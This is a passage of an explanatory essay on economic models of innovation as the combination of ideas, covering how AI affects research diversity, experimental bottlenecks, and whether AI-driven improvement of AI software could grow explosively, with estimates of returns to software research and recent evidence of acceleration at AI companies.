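*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, April 2026, revised October 2026) presents a newer model in which firms choose how different a pair of ideas to combine. The model represents this difference as distance in a space of ideas. Distant pairs succeed less often but add more to knowledge and earn larger profits, which last until the next innovation displaces the firm's own.

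In the model, AI does a given share of the research tasks. This lowers costs and makes every combination more likely to succeed, especially distant ones. In the baseline version without AI, a combination at distance 2 succeeds 37 percent as often as one at distance 1. With 80 percent of tasks automated, the figure is 68 percent. This encourages firms to try more distant combinations.

But AI also helps an innovating firm's rivals. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that a distant success opens up more opportunities for follow-up research, which attracts competitors who then displace the innovator sooner. A firm can therefore keep its monopoly longer by taking a smaller step, and this matters more as rivals become faster.

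The paper reports that distance peaks at about 80 percent automation in the baseline. In a second run, where distant successes open up more opportunities and extra firms interfere with each other less, the peak comes at about 25 percent. Solving the paper's equations at several levels of automation shows this difference.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Distance, baseline | Distance, second run |
|---|---|---|
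| near 0% | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| 25% | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 50% | 0.184 | 0.120 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.064 |
| near 100% | 0.191 | 0.036 |

In the baseline, AI nearly doubles the distance and then reduces it by only about 1 percent. In the second run, the distance falls by three-quarters from its peak, and the knowledge gained from each innovation falls from about 22 percent to 7 percent. Total knowledge still grows faster until about 70 percent automation, because innovations arrive more often, but its growth slows after that.

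This narrowing of search depends on the assumption about rivals. If distant successes opened no more opportunities than near ones, automation would never shorten the distance. Strong patents could also weaken the effect by covering follow-up inventions. Bazzichi and colleagues chose their parameter values for illustration, so the model shows that AI could narrow search, but not how likely this is or at what level of automation it would begin.

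They summarise models by Joshua Gans that put the two stages in the opposite order. Moderately capable AI makes it cheaper to work in areas that scientists already understand well, so research becomes more incremental. Only very capable AI leads scientists to take on more novel questions. In his models, AI's capability drives these changes much more than competition for profits does.

### Less diversity, more novelty?

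Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that AI can both reduce diversity and increase novelty. Language models tend to produce common phrases and ideas, and people tend to accept fluent answers, so work within each field becomes more alike. But a standard vocabulary makes it easier to carry ideas between fields. Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped path in which diversity falls first and new combinations follow, provided people treat AI output as raw material instead of a finished answer.

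AI could reduce the diversity of ideas and still increase the number of possible pairs. Suppose ten fields have ten ideas each, and specialists combine ideas only within their own field. They can form 450 pairs. If AI reduces each field to five ideas but lets everyone combine all of them, there are 1,225 pairs. If it leaves only three ideas per field, there are 435, slightly fewer than before. The outcome depends on how much diversity is lost, which Ghafouri's framework doesn't quantify. Even 1,225 possible pairs are of little use if everyone asks similar AI systems and tries the same few.

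Evidence for the decline in diversity is stronger than evidence for the recovery. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied shrinks by 4.6 percent. AI may not account for all of the threefold difference, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The data start in 1980, so they cover much older methods as well as today's chatbots. The 4.6 percent figure also doesn't measure new combinations, which could increase even within a narrower range of topics.

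AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, seems to have had the opposite effect. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. AlphaFold supplied data where they were missing, whereas a chatbot trained on existing papers has the most to draw on where scientists have already written a lot.

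Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI led to more insights from other fields but also to a shift towards safer questions.

In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes a case in which AI easily found combinations across distant fields, but specialists still had to select the worthwhile ones. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

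### More ideas than tests

Scientists already let AI influence what they try. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when working on a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Over half of their use was for reading and writing, however, so most of the help came before or after they had chosen a question.

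In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, AI saved scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

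A backlog of untested ideas can grow even when research speeds up. A laboratory that comes up with ten ideas a month and tests all ten has no backlog. If AI raises this to 20 ideas and 12 tests, the laboratory tests more ideas than before, but its backlog grows by eight a month. Those eight ideas are useful only if having more to choose from helps the laboratory pick 12 better ones to test. The survey doesn't show whether that happens.

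Checking AI output also takes up part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter.

There are a few direct comparisons of ideas from AI and from people. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two drugs, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two drugs that worked had been spread at random among the five choices, both would have been Co-Scientist's picks 30 percent of the time.

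In another of Google DeepMind's examples, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it gave five explanations and ranked first the one that his team had spent most of a decade working out and had not yet published. This is a more impressive example of choosing well among possible explanations, but the team spent much of that decade showing that the explanation was true. A correct guess at the start would have saved the team its wrong turns, but it would still have had to do the experiments.

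Two larger releases give success rates. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the about 4,000 mathematics problems it had given to an unreleased model, or roughly 9 percent. In November, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins that OpenAI's models had designed to bind to particular targets, with help from specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound.

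In George Smith's random library of short protein chains, only about one in a million bound to the antibody, compared with one in nine (11 percent) of OpenAI's designs. The targets and molecules were very different, so this is only a rough comparison. Joseph Watson and colleagues had already reported a higher rate, 19 percent, for a specialised design program in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), again with different targets. At a success rate of 11 percent, even perfect choices would increase binders per test only ninefold.

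### What it costs to find out

The similar success rates for mathematics and proteins hide a large difference in the cost of sorting the successes from the failures.

| Idea | How people check it | Typical time | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | Seconds to hours | The theorem may be trivial or badly stated |
| Software | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | The tests may miss a case |
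| Protein that binds a target | Laboratory measurement | Days to weeks | It may not work in a living body |
| Medicine | Trials on patients | About ten years | Rare side effects may appear later |

If 10 percent of an AI system's formal proofs are correct, a mathematician can have it write 1,000, run them through a proof checker and keep the 100 or so that pass. A laboratory that can test 50 proteins a week needs 20 weeks to test 1,000 designs. A drug company could not put 1,000 candidates through clinical trials.

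Even in mathematics, automated checking covers only part of the work. About 45 percent of the papers in OpenAI's release came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. People have to read the proofs that lack such code, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" as AI writes proofs faster than mathematicians can review them. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting, so someone still has to choose among the correct results.

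Medicine is at the other extreme. The industry group BIO found in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021) that only about 8 percent of drug programmes entering trials end in approval, after ten and a half years on average. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate. About 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, a rate similar to that of other drugs. The samples were very small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which ones would treat disease.

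Automated laboratories could raise testing capacity, but they are expensive. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind points out that cells still need time to grow and reactions need time to finish.

Running more experiments in parallel doesn't remove the wait for each result. This wait limits growth by combination because each success has to be available before anyone can build on it. If an experiment takes three weeks, a laboratory can fit 17 successive rounds into a year, whether it runs ten experiments per round or 10,000. A program that checks a result in an hour allows more than 8,000 rounds. A blow-up would require the time per round to keep shrinking towards zero, which is hard to imagine for experiments that depend on growing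 cells or organisms.

The slow steps also limit how much a project gains from speeding up the others. If laboratory work takes half of a project's time and AI makes the other half instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies an economic model to this problem. In the model, current AI roughly doubles research output in computational fields such as statistics and computer science, and AI that did every non-physical step would raise it up to 16-fold. These figures are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the report.

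Faster combination should therefore show up first in mathematics, software, and design problems that a computer can score, such as chip layout. In those fields, a success can become an ingredient for the next attempt within hours. Chemistry and protein design would follow as laboratories expand, and medicine would come last. National output would be a poor early indicator, since a thousand new theorems add almost nothing to it. Better software would raise output sooner, and it is also one of the main ingredients of AI research.

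## Whether AI that improves AI would grow explosively

AI researchers mostly write programs and run experiments on computers, and AI systems can now do much of both. A better AI system can therefore help build an even better one. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters now often discuss a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress by improving its software, even if the number of chips stays the same.

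### When research labour grows with the technology

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what would happen to growth if machines did the research. The answer depends on λ and φ, the two exponents in the idea production function. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI systems do all the research, research labour is proportional to A, and the function becomes

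dA/dt = c × A^λ × A^φ = c × A^(λ+φ).

The percentage growth rate of A is c × A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, this rate rises with A, so growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date. When φ is below 1, this condition is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) > 1. Forecasters call this ratio r, the returns to software research.

The next table shows three cases with λ = 0.5. A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 percent per unit of time.

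| Time | φ = 0.25 (r = 0.67) | φ = 0.5 (r = 1) | φ = 0.75 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.9 | 15 | 49 | 2,560,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

Each doubling of A takes 16 percent less time than the one before if φ is 0.75, and 19 percent more if φ is 0.25. In the second case A still grows without limit, but its growth rate has halved by time 4.

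A field can be far above the threshold without growing explosively if humans do the research. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5 if λ is 1. Chip density nevertheless grew at a steady rate for over 40 years, because the number of chip researchers rose by only about 7 percent a year instead of in proportion to density. For the whole US economy, the same calculation gives an r of about 0.3. At that value, growth would slow even if research labour rose in proportion to technology.

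### A loop without combinations

This loop doesn't need combinations. It would work the same way if AI software had a single part and all research improved that part.

The TAP equation, by contrast, contains no researchers. If only pairs can succeed, it corresponds to λ = 0 and φ = 2, so λ + φ exceeds 1 whether humans or AI do the research. A constant number of human inventors would eventually produce an explosion, and AI could change only its date, by raising the success coefficients. In the forecasters' loop, AI changes the kind of growth. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, percentage growth would keep slowing if the number of human researchers stayed constant, but A would blow up if AI did the research and the number of AI researchers rose with A.

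The two mechanisms can still give identical curves. If λ and φ are both 1, the loop follows the same square law as combining items in pairs, so hyperbolic AI progress wouldn't show that combinations had caused it.

### Estimates of the returns

If software improves and research input grows at steady rates, one can estimate r by dividing the first rate by the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. If research input doubled every year, r would be 2.6. If it rose eightfold, r would be 0.86, below the threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on whether "research input" means only the number of researchers or also includes the computing power for their experiments, which may grow much faster.

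*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain, and the data on both input and output are poor. Few areas of software have frequent measurements of progress. Computer chess is an exception, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses it as a test case.

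Forethought, another research group, is somewhat more confident that the loop would accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They give about a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, after the initial speed-up from automating AI research.

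A grows very differently under these values of r. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and the blow-up comes after about nine months. If r is 3.6, the blow-up comes after two and a half months. If r is 0.4, the second doubling takes almost three months and the third eight. Real software must have some limit to its efficiency, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far it could improve. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

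### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

An automated researcher still has to wait for experiments, which need computing power. If AI labour grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the new labour may be of no use. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The table shows how much research gets done when only labour increases, if labour and computing power are equally important at the start.

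| σ | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, research hits a ceiling, so extra AI labour can't sustain an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but λ is halved in the condition, which becomes λ/2 + φ > 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, σ is about 0. To see why size matters, suppose a company has a hundred times as much computing power as before, but its largest models also take a hundred times as much to train. The company can run a hundred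 times as many small experiments, but it can't train any more of its largest models.

Eth and Davidson expect companies to get around the limit, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a sixfold gain in efficiency lets a company repeat an experiment with a sixth of the computing power, the same chips can run six times as many. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size or ability. If they can learn it only from the largest models they can train, they will use the freed computing power to train still larger ones. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how well small experiments predict what works at full scale.

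Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers some support to each side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This suggests that software can advance a long way without ever-larger training runs. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

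Choosing better experiments is another way to save computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human result on each task served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as this baseline (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

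The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. It can't double forever on a given task, because it stops rising once a model matches the experts with its first experiment. The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

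People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI that does the same tasks more cheaply and AI that learns tasks only people could do before. If people still have to do 10 percent of the work on every project, the same staff can complete at most ten times as many projects as they could without AI. Making AI cheaper wouldn't raise this limit, but teaching it half the remaining human tasks would double it. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

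Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider shortages of labour, computing power and data. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. For AI to keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own, each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. They estimate that each point actually raises it by about 9 percent.

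That estimate leaves out improvements in choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added them, the loop became self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself in at most the upper half of that range, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, since the calculations assume that the recent trend on small tasks also holds in frontier research.

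Even if computing power and labour were plentiful, each training run would take time. Ord's condition implies that if every round took at least, say, a week, there would be no blow-up date. Even so, 52 rounds of large improvements in a year would be dramatic.

### How fast AI is improving

The evidence from companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

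The two statements can both be true. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. This help might only have kept progress from slowing as improvements became harder to find. Saying that AI helps in this way is also a much weaker claim than saying that the loop has become self-sustaining.

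Outside researchers found a clearer speed-up at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this estimate in detail in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

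METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but METR thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

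OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

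An earlier speed-up had a different cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to around April 2024 and connects it with more reinforcement learning and with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The next table compares the size of the changes.

| Measure | Start of faster period | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best models | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
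| Anthropic's version of the index | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |
| TasteVal, efficiency with computing power | December 2025 | 4.7 times |
| TasteVal, quality of final result | no clear change | – |

Part of the disagreement comes from the scales used to measure AI capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these scales has equal steps like a thermometer's, so a straight line on one may be a steep curve on another. TasteVal shows this within a single experiment. The best models now reach the experts' results much sooner, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

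Even with a perfect scale, a single speed-up wouldn't show that growth is hyperbolic. If AI doubled the pace of research once and the pace then stayed there, growth would be exponential again, only faster. Hyperbolic growth requires the pace to keep rising as AI improves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting linear, hyperbolic and other curves to part of the record and checking how well they predicted the rest. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But the acceleration came mainly from reasoning models, so even if a hyperbola fit well, that wouldn't show that AI labour had caused the acceleration. One new method also can't produce a series of further speed-ups.

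### Does the TAP equation apply to AI research?

Applying the TAP equation to AI would require counting methods, such as ways of filtering training data or adjusting a model's settings. It would also require the success coefficients, meaning the share of combinations that yield a new method. No published work seems to have measured either quantity. The transformer, the design behind most language models, could count as one method or as a dozen. Measuring the success coefficients would require records of failed experiments, which companies mostly keep to themselves.

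Without a count of items, we can't tell from the pace of progress whether the two-scale version of the equation would later blow up. Even steady sixfold growth every year would be consistent with either outcome.

AI research seems to work largely by combination, which is the best reason to take these mathematical models seriously. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final entries chosen by AI models. None contained a newly invented component. In runs at least half as efficient as the human experts, most entries combined known parts in a new way, while in less efficient runs most only tuned an existing recipe. The human experts were no more inventive, as about 72 percent of their entries were combinations, 20 percent were tuned recipes, and 8 percent included a substantially altered component.

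AI may therefore keep progressing for some time without inventing new components, much as American inventors have mostly recombined known functions since the 19th century. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

Combination models also give a possible reason why AI research could grow differently from other research. AI could help people search through combinations, as in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's models, but it could also make testing capacity grow more than proportionally with the stock of methods, which would make growth hyperbolic. Better methods can make experiments cheaper, help researchers choose which to run and supply more labour to design them.

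But this argument depends on testing capacity, which the TAP equation leaves out. When testing is the limit, growth depends on how much research gets done and how successful it is, as in the forecasters' loop.

An AI system that gets better at choosing experiments raises its own success rate, so Diamond's objection to constant success rates applies to AI, as does Felin and Singell's point that inventors narrow their search. The equation also gives no reason to expect an explosion with AI rather than centuries earlier or later.

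For AI, the TAP equation is so far only an analogy. Models in which testing is limited are more useful because they include things companies could measure, such as how many experiments they run and what share succeed as their stock of methods grows. Suppose a company's stock doubles and it can run ten times as many experiments, but the share that yield a useful method falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The company is then adding methods no faster than before.
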